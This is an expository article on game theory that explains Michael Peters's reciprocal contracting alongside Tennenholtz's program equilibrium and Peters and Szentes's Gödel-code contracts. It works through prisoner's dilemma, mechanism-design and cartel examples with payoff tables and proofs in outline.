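# Michael Peters's reciprocal contracting and program equilibrium

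## Background: commitments that depend on other commitments

In reciprocal contracting, an idea from economics, each party to a deal signs a contract whose terms depend on the contracts the other parties sign. In *Reciprocal contracting*, Peters (2015) built one game of this kind and showed that it reproduces every equilibrium outcome of a wide class of contracting games, including games whose rules an outside observer only partly understands. People who study AI agents care about this because a program can read another program's code before it acts, so its actions can depend on that code just as the terms of Peters's contracts depend on other contracts. The website of the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with risks from AI, includes work on such programs, such as *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018).

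### The prisoner's dilemma

The standard test case is a game that two players, Row and Column, play once. Each chooses to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. The table gives Row's payoff first and Column's second.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Row defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both players prefer 3 each to 1 each, but under the usual analysis they both defect and get 1 each. Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, lists the arguments for defecting. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices from which neither player gains by changing alone. Defecting also guarantees at least 1, while cooperating might bring 0. The argument Howard finds most powerful is that a player gets more by defecting, whatever the other player does: 4 instead of 3 if the other cooperates,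 and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects.

An unconditional promise to cooperate does not solve this problem, even if a court will enforce it. Suppose Row signs a contract making such a promise. Column would get 3 for cooperating and 4 for defecting, so Column defects and Row gets 0. Row's cooperation doesn't depend on anything Column does, so Column has no reason to return it. Each player wants a commitment contingent on the other's commitment, as *Program equilibrium* (van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge, 2011) puts it, but it is difficult to define such a commitment precisely.

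### Why "I cooperate if you do" is not yet a contract

Shops that promise to match a rival's price seem to have solved the problem. Peters and Szentes (2009) examine this kind of promise in *Definable and Contractible Contracts*, a working paper that *Econometrica* published in 2012. Suppose firm A commits to charge a high price if firm B does, and to sell at cost if B charges anything less. If A moves first and B believes the commitment, B can do no better than charge the high price too.

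Now suppose the firms move at the same time. If B charges the high price unconditionally, A would do better to drop its conditional contract and undercut B. To prevent that, B needs a conditional contract too. Suppose each firm therefore commits to charge the high price if the other does, and to sell at cost otherwise. Both firms charging the high price is consistent with these contracts, but so is both selling at cost. In game theory, each combination of choices has to give each player one payoff, but this pair of contracts allows two.

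With other wordings, no outcome can satisfy both commitments. For example, two firms might each commit to a price strictly below the other's. Peters and Szentes also give the example of two economists whose contracts each guarantee more pay than anyone else in the department. An outside mediator could pick an outcome, but the contracts were meant to make a mediator unnecessary.

The other example comes from American tax law. Pennsylvania exempts nonresidents who work there from its state tax if their home state has a "reciprocal agreement" that does the same for Pennsylvanians. Suppose two states would both gain from exempting each other's commuters. If state B grants the exemption unconditionally, state A has no reason to grant it back, just as the promise failed in the prisoner's dilemma. If each law instead reads "we exempt your residents if you exempt ours", the two laws are consistent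 with both mutual exemption and mutual taxation.

The Pennsylvania wording works better than price matching because it makes the exemption depend on the other state's law, whereas price matching depends on the other firm's action. But the term "reciprocal agreement" is circular, since it means a law that exempts the residents of any state that has a reciprocal agreement. Spelling out the definition gives a law that exempts the residents of any state that exempts the residents of any state, and so on without end.

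A legislature, or an economist, could resolve this by adding "reciprocal contract" to the list of permitted contracts and decreeing that two of them produce mutual exemption. Peters and Szentes object that this assumes the result. The added term also doesn't cover unequal deals. If the best deal has A exempting fully and B only partly, the two laws must refer to each other instead of to themselves, and the drafters need a new special term for each side. Peters and Szentes wanted a language rich enough for players to write such terms themselves.

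### Programs that compare their texts

Computer science already had a way to write a finite text that refers to itself. In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) imagines that each player submits a program and a computer runs them all. He borrows John von Neumann's observation that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. For the prisoner's dilemma, he proposes a program that cooperates if the other player's program has the same text as its own, and defects otherwise.

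The program avoids the endless regress by comparing two strings of characters, rather than predicting what the other program will do or what the other program predicts about it. The comparison always takes finite time and gives one answer, so every pair of programs leads to exactly one outcome.

With the payoffs above, each player gets 3 when both submit the program, because the texts match. If Column submits any other program, the texts differ, so Row's program defects and Column gets 1 by defecting or 0 by cooperating. Column therefore loses at least 2 by switching. The same is true for Row, so the pair is what Tennenholtz calls a program equilibrium, a Nash equilibrium of the game in which players choose programs. Neither player can get 4 by changing only their own program, because any program that defects here has a different text, which makes the other player's program defect too. Mutual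 defection is also an equilibrium, since no program can earn more than 1 against one that always defects.

R. Preston McAfee described the trick before Tennenholtz did, in an unpublished 1984 paper. Howard found it independently in 1988 and gave a working BASIC program that recognises its own text.

Howard also saw that comparing the programs' text fails if one copy has a few extra spaces, even though the spaces don't change what the program does. The natural fix is to compare the programs' behaviour instead, but as van der Hoek and colleagues note, no general procedure can decide whether two programs behave alike.

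Programs of this sort can sustain other deals besides mutual cooperation. The general result uses the minmax payoff, the lowest payoff that the other players can hold a player to when that player responds as well as possible. In the prisoner's dilemma, Column hurts Row most by defecting. Row's best reply is also to defect, which yields 1. Column cannot lower Row's payoff further by randomizing, because any chance that Column cooperates raises Row's payoff from defecting above 1. The minmax payoff is therefore 1 for each player.

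Tennenholtz proves that in any finite game, any payoffs the players could obtain by choosing their actions independently, possibly at random, can arise in a program equilibrium, provided each player gets at least their minmax payoff. Economists call results like this folk theorems. Older folk theorems concern games that the same players repeat indefinitely, where a player who cheats is punished in later rounds, while Tennenholtz's applies to games played once.

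All the players submit the same program text, which contains two lists. The first gives each player's agreed action. The second gives, for each player who might deviate, the actions the others can take to hold that player to the minmax payoff. Each copy of the program looks up which player it acts for and compares the other players' texts with its own. If they all match, it takes its agreed action. If one differs, it does its part in punishing the player who submitted that text.

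This does not favour fair agreements. For example, an agreement could have Row always cooperate and Column cooperate half the time, giving Row an average of 1.5 and Column 3.5. Both figures exceed 1, so the agreement is an equilibrium, and Row can only lose by withdrawing alone after submitting the program.

Peters and Szentes raise the technical objection that the proof shows how to reach payoffs at or above the minmax level but does not exclude program equilibria in which some player gets less. The minmax payoff is defined with the victim replying to the punishment, whereas programs that read the victim's code can fit the punishment to the reply. This gap is harmless in the prisoner's dilemma, because a program that always defects gets at least 1 against any opponent, but it matters much more in games where players have private information.

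### From one designer to many

Peters came to the subject through a different field, mechanism design. A mechanism designer, such as an auctioneer, is a central party that collects reports from the players and enforces the actions it assigns. The designer does not know the players' types, which are their private information, such as how much a buyer values a good. The rules must therefore be incentive compatible, so that no player gains by misreporting their type, and individually rational, so that no player gains by refusing to take part, given the punishment that follows a refusal.

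A designer could try endlessly many auctions and bargaining procedures, but the revelation principle makes the search manageable. *A Note on Competing Mechanisms and the Revelation Principle* (Peck 1997) credits the principle to Allan Gibbard and Roger Myerson, among others. It says that a designer can reproduce any equilibrium outcome of any procedure with a direct mechanism, which asks the players for their types and gives them no reason to lie. Suppose a buyer who values a painting at $100 would bid $60 in a certain auction. The designer can replace the auction with a form that asks for the buyer's value and enters the $60 bid on her behalf. She has no reason to lie on the form, because it already enters the bid she would have chosen. An economist can therefore work out which outcomes are achievable by solving a set of inequalities, without studying each procedure.

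This stops working in what economists call a competing mechanism game, where several parties write contracts and the people they deal with can see the competing offers. In *Competing Mechanisms*, a survey of the field, Peters illustrates the problem with a computer he found on Amazon for $689. A box beside the price offered a two-year warranty for $77.99. He left it unticked and went to the cart, where he found a protection plan for $56.99. He had skipped the first offer because he had seen this sales technique before, not because of how much he valued a warranty. His click therefore carried information about the market that a mechanism that collects only his valuation would miss.

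Peck turns this into a counterexample. Three consumers, one each of types a, b and c, choose between two firms, and firm 2 picks its selling rules at random. Firm 1 has one unit to sell, at $1 or $2, and asks its customers only for their types. Under one of firm 2's rules, b always goes to firm 2, leaving a and c at firm 1. Consumer c knows this, claims to be type b and pays $1. Under another rule, firm 2 destroys its product, and b might go to firm 1. If two customers both claimed to be b, they would get nothing, so c tells the truth and pays $2.

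If firm 1's procedure is replaced with one that makes truth-telling worthwhile, the new procedure cannot reproduce the original prices. In both situations firm 1 can face exactly a and c. If they report truthfully, it receives the same two reports and must charge the same price. The original procedure could charge $1 in one situation and $2 in the other because the lie conveyed information about what firm 2 was doing.

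Firm 1 could ask consumers to report firm 2's mechanism along with their own type. But firm 2's mechanism may depend on reports about firm 1's, which may depend on reports about firm 2's. Peck illustrates this with two firms that each try to price slightly below the other, which creates the same circularity that spoils price-matching contracts. In 1999, Larry Epstein and Peters found a mathematically sound way to describe such reports, but Peters considers the resulting messages too complicated to use.

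Market information also changes what competition can produce. Peters's survey gives an example by the economist Takuro Yamashita. Raising every payoff in the example by 1 gives the prisoner's dilemma above with three onlookers added. The onlookers take no actions that affect payoffs, but they prefer mutual cooperation and can send messages. Row and Column each commit to do whatever a majority of the onlookers recommend. If both have made that commitment, the onlookers recommend cooperation to both. If one player offers a different contract, the onlookers tell the other player to defect, and the deviator gets at most 1. No onlooker gains by sending a different message, since the remaining two outvote it. Row and Column therefore cooperate, although neither has read the other's contract.

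In a market, cooperation between sellers means high prices. The travel site Cheapair promised to refund customers the difference if a competitor later cut the price of their flight. The promise leaves competitors little to gain from cutting the price. Peters concludes that easy entry and many sellers do not guarantee a good outcome for buyers.

An economist also can't always write down the game and solve it. Bidding rings, for example, agree on their punishments in secret because the agreements are illegal. Peters (2012), in *Reciprocal Mechanisms*, raises this obstacle alongside the failure of the revelation principle. To get around both, he stopped modelling the hidden rules and looked for one simple game that could stand in for them. Peters (2011), in *On the Revelation Principle and Reciprocal Mechanisms in Competing Mechanism Games*, explains that the building block came from von Neumann's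 observation about programs. He treats a contract as a set of instructions that can also serve as an input to other contracts.

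## Reciprocal contracts in the prisoner's dilemma, compared with programs

The simplest version of Peters's idea, in his 2011 working paper, uses named contracts and needs no source code. The players simultaneously and publicly announce one name each. Each player is bound to the contract they name, and the other player's contract can also depend on that name. A name is therefore both an instruction and a message, as a program was for von Neumann.

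For the prisoner's dilemma the list has three names, written with the Greek letter theta. A player who signs θc always cooperates, and a player who signs θd always defects. A player who signs θ* cooperates if the other player signs θ* too, and defects otherwise. With the same payoffs as before, the players now face this game:

| | Column signs θ* | Column signs θc | Column signs θd |
|---|---|---|---|
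| **Row signs θ\*** | 3, 3 | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **Row signs θc** | 0, 4 | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Row signs θd** | 1, 1 | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If both players sign θ*, each gets 3. If Column switches to θc, Row defects while Column cooperates, and Column gets 0. If Column switches to θd, both defect and Column gets 1. Row faces the same choices, so neither player gains by switching alone, and both signing θ* is an equilibrium.

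It is also an equilibrium for both players to sign θd. Against θd, a player gets 1 from θd, 1 from θ* and 0 from θc, so neither player gains by switching. But this equilibrium is fragile, because θ* never gives a player less than θd does, and it gives 3 instead of 1 if the other player also signs θ*. Unlike θc, the unconditional promise to cooperate, θ* doesn't risk leaving Row with 0.

θ* appears in its own definition only as a label, so the definition isn't circular. Similarly, under a rule that players holding a red ticket cooperate with anyone else who holds one, players can see that a ticket is red without knowing what it means. In his 2012 version, Peters writes that reciprocal contracts "aren't self referential at all".

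### Two names for the same deal

Suppose the list also contains θ**, which commits a player to cooperate if the other player signs θ**, and to defect otherwise. If Row signs θ* and Column signs θ**, neither has signed the contract that the other's contract requires for cooperation. Both players therefore defect and get 1 each, even though both contracts were meant to bring about cooperation.

This mismatch is not an equilibrium, since either player would gain 2 by switching to the other's name. But the players sign at the same time, so they can't see which name to switch to. If each tosses a coin to pick one of the two names, the names match half the time and each player gets 2 on average. With ten names, the average falls to 1.2. These random choices are equilibria, because every name does equally well against an opponent who picks at random.

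Tennenholtz's programs have the same weakness. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer call his equilibria "very brittle" and study programs that run the opponent's program instead of comparing texts.

### Proposals for more than two players

With three or more players, a contract has to specify who punishes whom and how. Peters replaces θ* with a longer name containing a proposal that lists a cooperative action for each player and, for each possible dissenter, the action every other player takes in response. A player who signs a proposal takes their cooperative action if all the others sign the same proposal. If exactly one of the others signs something else, the player carries out the punishment listed for that dissenter.

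Suppose three neighbours, Ann, Ben and Cara, each decide whether to pay towards a shared road. Each payment costs the payer 3 and improves the road by an amount worth 2 to each neighbour. If all three pay, each gets 6 - 3 = 3. If nobody pays, each gets 0. Without a contract nobody pays, because paying costs 3 and brings the payer only 2.

Now suppose they all sign a proposal that has all three pay, but has the other two withhold payment if one refuses. If Cara signs anything else, Ann and Ben each find exactly one contract that differs from their own, and both withhold. Cara then gets 0 if she withholds and loses 1 if she pays. Her minmax payoff is therefore 0, so she does better by signing the proposal, which gives her 3.

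The neighbours can sustain a less equal deal in the same way. If Ann pays nothing while Ben and Cara pay, Ann gets 4 and the other two get 1 each. Neither Ben nor Cara would gain by refusing alone, because whoever refused would get only 0. Ben wouldn't sign a deal in which he alone pays, because it would leave him with −1 and he can always get at least 0 by withholding.

A proposal can sustain any combination of actions that gives every player at least the minmax payoff. The argument is Tennenholtz's, with names in place of program texts. The other players respond with the same minmax punishment whichever other contract a dissenter chooses, so a player gains nothing by dissenting.

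This game also has no equilibrium in definite actions that gives a player less than the minmax payoff. Such a player could switch to a contract that fixes one action unconditionally, as θc and θd do. The other contracts react only to the name being different from a proposal, so they produce the same actions whichever unconditional contract the player picks. The player can therefore choose the best reply to those actions and get at least the minmax payoff. This closes the gap that Peters and Szentes found in Tennenholtz's proof.

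The list of names grows quickly with the number of players. With n players, a proposal specifies one cooperative action and n − 1 punishments for each player, or n² entries in total. If each player has k possible actions, there are k to the power n² proposals. The prisoner's dilemma has 16, including θ*. The road game has 512, and all three neighbours pay in 64 of those. Neighbours who agree about paying but write down different punishments therefore count as disagreeing, which makes the problem of mismatched names worse.

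Peters revised what happens when a player's proposal differs from two or more of the others. In the 2011 version, that player still takes the cooperative action. If Ann signs the proposal while Ben and Cara both sign contracts to withhold, Ann pays anyway and loses 1. In the 2012 version, the players choose their actions freely in such cases. The change does not affect whether a shared proposal is an equilibrium, because that test changes only one player's contract at a time, but it protects a player who signs when two or more others do not.

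All of this assumes that someone can enforce the punishments. Celik and Peters (2014), in *Reciprocal Relationships and Mechanism Design*, drop that assumption, so any disagreement voids every contract and leaves the players free to act as they like. They compare this to a couple discussing marriage, who keep the same choices as before if they cannot agree on terms. When payoffs are known and the game without contracts has a single equilibrium, any deal must give each player at least as much as that equilibrium does.

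This makes no difference in the prisoner's dilemma or the road game, where the player's payoff without a contract equals the minmax payoff, but it matters for a cartel. Celik and Peters give the example of a firm that threatens to cut its price to zero if a rival won't join. Without enforcement the threat isn't credible, because the firm wouldn't want to carry it out.

### A contract that computes its own code number

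Peters and Szentes used a harder method, with no list of names. They let players write any contract they can express in a formal language of logic and arithmetic. A fixed rule turns each finite text in the language into a different whole number, called its Gödel code after the logician Kurt Gödel. A contract is a text that defines a player's action as a function of the Gödel codes of the other players' contracts.

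Row wants a contract under which Row cooperates if Column has signed the same text. In general, the contract can't identify that text by including its own code number, because inserting a number changes the text and therefore its code.

Peters and Szentes get around it with a template that has a blank in it. Here is the construction in words, with made-up code numbers (real ones would be enormous):

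1. Write this template: "Let x be ___. Find the text whose code is x, write x in its blank, and compute the code of the result. Cooperate if the other contract has that code. Otherwise defect."
2. Compute the template's code. Suppose it is 500.
3. Write 500 in the template's blank. The result is a complete contract, and its code is a different number, say 812.
4. To apply the contract, find text 500, which is the template. Write 500 in its blank, which gives the contract from step 3. Its code is 812.

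Row therefore cooperates exactly when Column's contract has code 812, which is the code of Row's own contract. The contract's text doesn't contain the number 812, but anyone can compute it from the number 500, which the text does contain. If both players sign this contract, each gets 3. If one player switches to a contract with any other text, that contract has a different code, so the other player defects and the one who switched gets at most 1.

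This gives a finite version of the endless tax law. It also works for unequal deals. If state A is to exempt commuters fully and state B only partly, each state writes its own template with two blanks, and both states fill the blanks with the codes of the two templates. Each law then contains enough information to compute the other's code. With more players, each template has more blanks.

Peters and Szentes use these contracts to prove a folk theorem for finite games with known payoffs. If players don't randomize, a combination of actions can be an equilibrium outcome exactly when it gives each player at least their minmax payoff, calculated on the assumption that punishers don't randomize either. The contracts that sustain these outcomes work like Peters's proposals, but use code numbers instead of names.

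Peters and Szentes show that nothing else is possible by relying on contracts that leave their signer a choice among several actions. A player can always secure at least the minmax payoff by signing a contract that leaves every action open, seeing which actions the other contracts permit, and then choosing.

The theorem also shows when contracts don't help. In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin. One wins 1 from the other if the sides match and loses 1 if they don't. If a punisher must pick a definite side, the other player can always respond with the winning side, so each player's minmax payoff is 1. But the winnings always add up to zero, so no outcome gives both players 1. Peters points out in his survey that the game therefore has no equilibrium in definite actions with these contracts, just as it has none without them.

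### Why Peters and Szentes did not use programs

A computer could run the contracts in this proof, and Peters and Szentes tell readers who insist on computability to consider only programs. But they allow any definable function, meaning one that a finite formula in their language describes. Definable functions include every function that a program can compute and some that no program can compute.

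One reason Peters and Szentes use formulas instead of programs is that a program may run forever, and then it doesn't determine its owner's action. Tennenholtz avoids this by using a language without loops, in which every program stops. For other languages, he requires each program to reach an action whatever the other players submit. Peters and Szentes find it arbitrary to admit only programs that stop. A formula avoids the problem because it is either true or false for any given numbers, even if no one can calculate which.

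Their other reason is that a formula can match a contract by its behaviour, whereas a program has to match another program's text. For example, a contract could commit Row to cooperate if Column's contract defines the same function as a certain target contract, even if the two differ in wording or spacing.

But a formula may have a definite answer that nobody has any way to find, so a judge might never learn what such a contract requires. This is hard to reconcile with Peters and Szentes's aim that players should be able to work out from the contracts which actions to take. The contracts they use to sustain agreements compare code numbers rather than behaviour anyway, so an extra space breaks them just as it breaks Tennenholtz's program. The extra formulas are of little use to anyone writing a contract that a court or computer has to apply. They matter for the theorem, which shows that even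 this very broad class of contracts can't push a player below the minmax payoff.

### Names, code numbers and source code

The three constructions differ mainly in how a player recognises that the others have made the same commitment.

| | Peters | Peters and Szentes | Tennenholtz |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Each player submits** | a name from a fixed list | a text that defines a function of code numbers | a program |
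| **Agreement means** | the names match | the codes match the targets that each text computes | the program texts match |
| **Self-reference** | none | a template filled with its own code | a program that reads its own file |
| **If someone submits nonsense** | impossible, since only listed names count | the text still has a code, so the others' contracts still work | the player gets a very low payoff |
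| **What spoils agreement** | another name for the same deal | another wording of the same deal | another wording of the same deal |

Reciprocal contracts and programs also differ in who carries out the commitments. Tennenholtz has a computer run the programs, and he notes that the computer may be viewed as a mediator. Peters and Szentes have in mind an ordinary legal system, which provides redress if a player breaks a contract.

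Another difference is that Tennenholtz's programs can randomize, but only independently of each other. Suppose two friends want to meet at one of two cafés. If they meet at the first, one gets 2 and the other gets 1. If they meet at the second, these payoffs are reversed, and if they miss each other, both get 0. If a shared coin toss picks the café, each gets 1.5 on average. If they randomize independently, the best equal average payoff is 0.75, because they end up in different cafés half the time.

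Adam Kalai and colleagues later showed how two players can coordinate in this way through commitments that depend on each other. Peters and Szentes use this method to extend their theorem, and Peters builds the method into his game.

### The case for a ready-made list

Two years earlier, Peters and Szentes had rejected shortcuts like the list of θc, θd and θ*, because such a shortcut assumes the result and doesn't cover unequal deals. They also complained that it leaves out contracts that are reciprocal in spirit, such as the endless tax law.

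Peters replies that he wants to know which outcomes contracts can sustain, not which contracts people would write. He claims the same freedom to restrict contracts that the revelation principle gives economists who study a single designer. His full list also resolves the complaint about unequal deals, because it contains a proposal for every combination of cooperative actions and punishments.

The reply succeeds only if the short list loses no outcomes. For games with known payoffs and definite actions, Peters and Szentes proved that their much larger set of contracts sustains exactly the outcomes that give each player at least the minmax payoff. Peters's list sustains the same outcomes, so it loses none. The justification for the short list therefore depends on their harder construction.

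In his survey, Peters traces this to what he and Szentes call the invariant punishment property. A player can write a contract that leads to any action they want to take without changing how everyone else responds. The others then can't fit their punishment to the action, so a list with one fixed punishment for each dissenter is enough.

None of this helps people write an actual contract, because someone would still have to draw up the list and a court would have to accept it.

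## Private information and unknown rules: what Peters proved

In the road game, the neighbours know what the road is worth to each of them, and an observer can list every contract they might sign. Members of a bidding ring, by contrast, don't know one another's values, and an investigator sees only some of their messages and contracts. In the published 2015 article, Peters asks which outcomes are possible when an observer understands only part of the game. He answers with a set of inequalities that the observer can write down from the visible part of the game: the players' possible actions, their payoffs and the likelihood of each combination of types.

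### Who submits what, and who sees it

In the 2012 working paper, the game has two stages. In the first stage, each player submits a proposal, along with a declaration of their own type and a number between 0 and 1. As in the road game, a proposal specifies what everyone does if all the players agree and what they do against each possible dissenter. But its entries are now rules, such as "ask for $1 if either buyer declares a low value, and $3 otherwise", instead of fixed actions.

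The proposals are always public. Who sees the declared types and the numbers depends on how far the proposals agree.

| Proposals | Who sees the types and numbers | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| All match | everyone | all carry out the agreed rules |
| One differs | everyone except the dissenter | the others carry out the punishment, and the dissenter chooses freely |
| Wider disagreement | nobody | everyone chooses freely |

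In the second stage, the players can send each other private messages that bind nobody. Anyone still uncommitted then picks an action.

The dissenter does not learn the others' types in this game, because that information would weaken the punishment. A dissenter who knew the types could predict the others' actions and choose the best reply, rather than having to settle for an action that does well on average.

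### A coin toss that nobody controls

Many agreements need a random choice. Suppose two of four players are sellers who agree that one of them, chosen at random, will hold back its goods. Each would rather sell, so neither trusts the other to make the choice.

The numbers from the first stage replace the coin. Suppose the four players submit 0.62, 0.35, 0.81 and 0.47. The sum is 2.25, and its fractional part is 0.25. Under the proposal, seller 1 holds back if the fractional part is above 0.5, and seller 2 holds back otherwise, so in this case seller 2 holds back.

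Seller 2 submitted the 0.35. Submitting 0.65 would have made the fraction 0.55 and shifted the loss to seller 1, but seller 2 had to choose before seeing the other numbers. The fraction is like the position of a clock hand. If the others pick their numbers at random, with every value equally likely, their total leaves the hand at a random position, and turning it further by any fixed amount keeps its position random. Seller 2 therefore faces even odds whatever number it submits, and has no reason not to pick at random too. Peters took this device from Kalai and colleagues.

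The fraction can also produce unequal odds. To choose among three plans with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, the players use the first plan for fractions up to 0.2, the second up to 0.7 and the third above that. They all read the same fraction, so they all follow the same plan even though each contract binds only its signer.

### The two conditions

An outcome rule ω gives the players' actions, possibly random, for each combination of types t. Player i's type is tᵢ, the other players' types are t₋ᵢ, and player i's payoff is uᵢ. E is the average over whatever player i doesn't know.

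The rule is incentive compatible if, for every player i, every true type tᵢ and every false type t′ᵢ,

E[uᵢ(ω(t), t) | tᵢ] ≥ E[uᵢ(ω(t′ᵢ, t₋ᵢ), t) | tᵢ].

The left side is player i's expected payoff from reporting its type honestly, and the right side is its expected payoff from claiming to be type t′ᵢ while the others are honest.

The rule is individually rational if the others have a punishment ρᵢ for each player i such that, for every type tᵢ,

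E[uᵢ(ω(t), t) | tᵢ] ≥ max over aᵢ of E[uᵢ(aᵢ, ρᵢ(t₋ᵢ), t) | tᵢ].

The right side is the minmax payoff adapted to private information. It is the most that player i can expect after refusing to take part and then choosing the best action aᵢ. The punishment may depend on the punishers' types but not on aᵢ. Peters states the condition this way in 2011, and the 2012 version adds advice that the punishers send to player i.

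### The theorem in both directions

Any outcome rule ω that meets both conditions is an equilibrium outcome of the reciprocal contracting game. In that equilibrium, all players submit the same proposal containing ω and the punishments, declare their true types and pick their numbers at random. Under the incentive condition, a player gains nothing by declaring a false type. Picking a number in some other way doesn't change the odds. A player who submits a different proposal faces the punishment, which the participation condition makes no better than agreeing.

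The proof of the converse starts from an equilibrium of some other contracting game, whose rules may be hidden. A player of one type can always behave as another type would. If doing so made the player better off, the original behaviour would not be an equilibrium, so the incentive condition holds.

For the participation condition, Peters assumes that the game is regular, meaning that every player can always reach a point where they can choose any action without affecting what the others do. Let ρᵢ be the others' average behaviour when player i heads for that point. Player i could have gone there and taken the best action against ρᵢ, so player i's equilibrium payoff must be at least as high as the payoff from doing so.

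Every equilibrium outcome of a regular game therefore meets the two conditions, and the reciprocal contracting game can reproduce it. An economist can solve the inequalities to look for the most harmful outcome a cartel could sustain, without knowing how the cartel negotiates.

A particular market may allow far fewer outcomes than this game does, for instance because its sellers can only post prices. An observer who knows of such a limit can include it in the calculation. For example, a player who can't make commitments will take an assigned action only if it is a best reply given what that player has learned.

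### Contracts that take away a move

Matching pennies shows why the theorem needs regularity. Player 1 wins 1 when the two players' sides match. Without contracts, both players choose sides at random and each gets 0 on average. But if player 2 must sign either "heads" or "tails", while player 1 may sign a contract that responds to player 2's, then player 1 signs "whatever player 2 signs" and always wins.

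Player 2 now loses 1 every time. This breaks the participation condition, because player 2 can average at least 0 against any fixed behaviour by player 1. Under the contracts, player 2 can no longer choose a side without player 1 reacting to it, as the original game allowed. Peters would treat this as a different game, in which player 2 moves first, and apply the theorem to that game.

Peters calls regularity a relatively weak restriction, but it excludes some well-known models. In Yamashita's game, the onlookers see a deviator's contract before they recommend a response, so they can fit the punishment to the deviator's action. In his survey, Peters describes an example by Balázs Szentes in which this pushes a player's payoff below the minmax level. Han (2021), in *Robust Equilibria in General Competing Mechanism Games*, avoids the problem by letting sellers send messages to their own contracts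 at the same time as the buyers do. A seller can then choose an action after committing to a contract, without revealing it in advance.

An observer who can't see the rules can't check directly that they are regular. Assuming that they are regular is reasonable when anyone can leave the talks and act unobserved, but doubtful when rivals can watch what a defector does and respond.

### Why the 2012 version needs four players

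The 2011 version works for any number of players, but its players report their types after the proposals become public. A player who sees that a punishment is coming might prefer to lie. This is not a problem under Bayesian equilibrium, which the 2011 version uses, because nobody dissents in equilibrium. The 2012 version uses perfect Bayesian equilibrium, which requires each player's plan to make sense even after someone unexpectedly dissents. Peters therefore has players declare their types in the 2012 version before anyone knows whether someone will dissent.

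The result needs at least four players because of how the punishers advise the dissenter. With four players, the dissenter hears from three punishers and follows a recommendation if at least two of them make it. A single punisher who sends different advice is outvoted, so no punisher gains by doing so. With three players there would be only two punishers, and if they disagreed, the dissenter couldn't tell which one to believe.

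A dissenter can ignore advice, so sending it never makes a punishment harsher. The limit therefore seems to come from this proof rather than from what small groups can agree on. In the survey, Peters states a version of the theorem for seven or more players who communicate privately.

### A cartel in a double auction

Peters illustrates the theorem with two sellers, each with one unit that is worth nothing to them, and two buyers, who each want one unit. Each buyer values a unit at either 1 or 3. The two buyers' values are equal with probability 3/4, and high and low values are equally likely.

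All four submit bids. The two highest bidders end up with the units, the price is the third-highest bid, and buyers win ties against sellers. A seller can therefore keep a unit by bidding high. Without contracts, there are equilibria in which everyone bids the same price, up to 1. Both units always sell, and each seller gets at most 1.

The sellers can do better if one of them, chosen by the random-number device, holds back a unit whenever either buyer has a low value. The chosen seller bids 10/3 and the other bids 1. Buyers with high values bid 10/3 and those with low values bid 1.

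| Buyers' values | Probability | Price | Units sold | Average per seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | 3/8 | 10/3 | 2 | 10/3 |
| 3 and 1 | 1/4 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 1 and 1 | 3/8 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |

Each seller expects 3/8 × 10/3 + 5/8 × 1/2 = 25/16, or about 1.56.

The price of 10/3 is the highest at which a high-value buyer will tell the truth. If p is the price when both values are high, an honest high-value buyer has an expected payoff of 3/4 × (3 − p) + 1/4 × (3 − 1). A high-value buyer who claims a low value gets nothing if the other buyer's value is high, and has an even chance of a unit at price 1 if the other's value is low, so the expected payoff from lying is 1/4 × 1/2 × 2 = 1/4. The two payoffs are equal when p = 10/3.

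This price is more than the unit is worth to the buyer. A high-value buyer loses 1/3 when the other buyer's value is also high and gains 2 when it is low, for an average gain of 1/4. The contract requires the buyer to complete the purchase even at a loss.

The buyers sign this agreement too. If one buyer refuses, the other three players bid 3, so that buyer cannot buy at a profit. If one seller refuses, the others bid 0. A high-value buyer would expect a payoff of 2 in the no-contract equilibrium with a price of 1, but refusing alone yields 0, so the buyer signs for a payoff of 1/4.

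The deal also wastes goods. With probability 5/8, a buyer who values a unit at 1 goes without while a seller keeps one that is worth nothing to them, so the expected loss is 5/8. The survey gives the loss as half the low value, which is correct only if the buyers' values always match. "Cooperative" behaviour in this literature means keeping to an agreement, even one that forms a cartel.

The comparison with 1 covers only the equilibria in which everyone bids the same price. Peters notes that when the buyers' values are far apart, as 1 and 3 may be, there may be other equilibria with prices sometimes above the low value. He also shows that sellers could reach the collusive outcome without asking buyers to sign anything in advance, by each posting the high price on a website with a refund promise much like Cheapair's.

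### How much of the mediator remains

In the mechanism design version of this auction, a mediator collects the types, tosses the coin and assigns the bids. With reciprocal contracts, the players toss the coin and make the bids themselves, but a court still has to enforce the contracts. Without a court, a high-value buyer would bid less than 10/3.

The 2012 game also needs a way to keep the declared types secret at first. Players submit them with their proposals, before anyone knows who should be allowed to read them. A locked box or a piece of software has to hold the declarations, compare the proposals and release the declarations to everyone except a lone dissenter. It only applies fixed rules, but the players have to trust it. Forges (2016), in *Cheap talk and commitment in Bayesian games*, contrasts her model, in which the players talk without a mediator, with earlier ones, including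 those of Peters and Szentes and of Celik and Peters.

With enough players, cross-checking can replace part of this machinery. Suppose player 1 privately tells three others the same thing. Player 2 asks players 3 and 4 what they heard and believes the majority. Neither of them can change player 2's mind alone, so neither gains by lying. The private message then works much like a public one. Peters uses this example to argue that forbidding public announcements would do little to restrain a cartel.

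### Public types and unenforceable punishments

In Peters and Szentes's model, players can reveal their types only through their contracts, which everyone can read. If the punishers' contracts reveal their types so that the punishment can depend on them, the dissenter learns those types too. This weakens the punishment, so contracts support fewer outcomes than a central designer could. Peters's game supports more outcomes because it lets the punishers share information that the dissenter can't see.

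In 2016, Celik and Peters published a model in the *Canadian Journal of Economics* in which no one can enforce punishments. Players have private types, so a contract offer may also reveal something about the player who made it. That information changes how everyone behaves afterwards, even if the deal collapses.

Celik and Peters use an example with two firms whose costs are private. Firm 1's cost per unit is 48 or 56, firm 2's is 52 or 80, and the market price is 80 minus their total output. Suppose each cost is equally likely. If talks fail and neither firm has revealed anything, a low-cost firm 1 expects a profit of 196.

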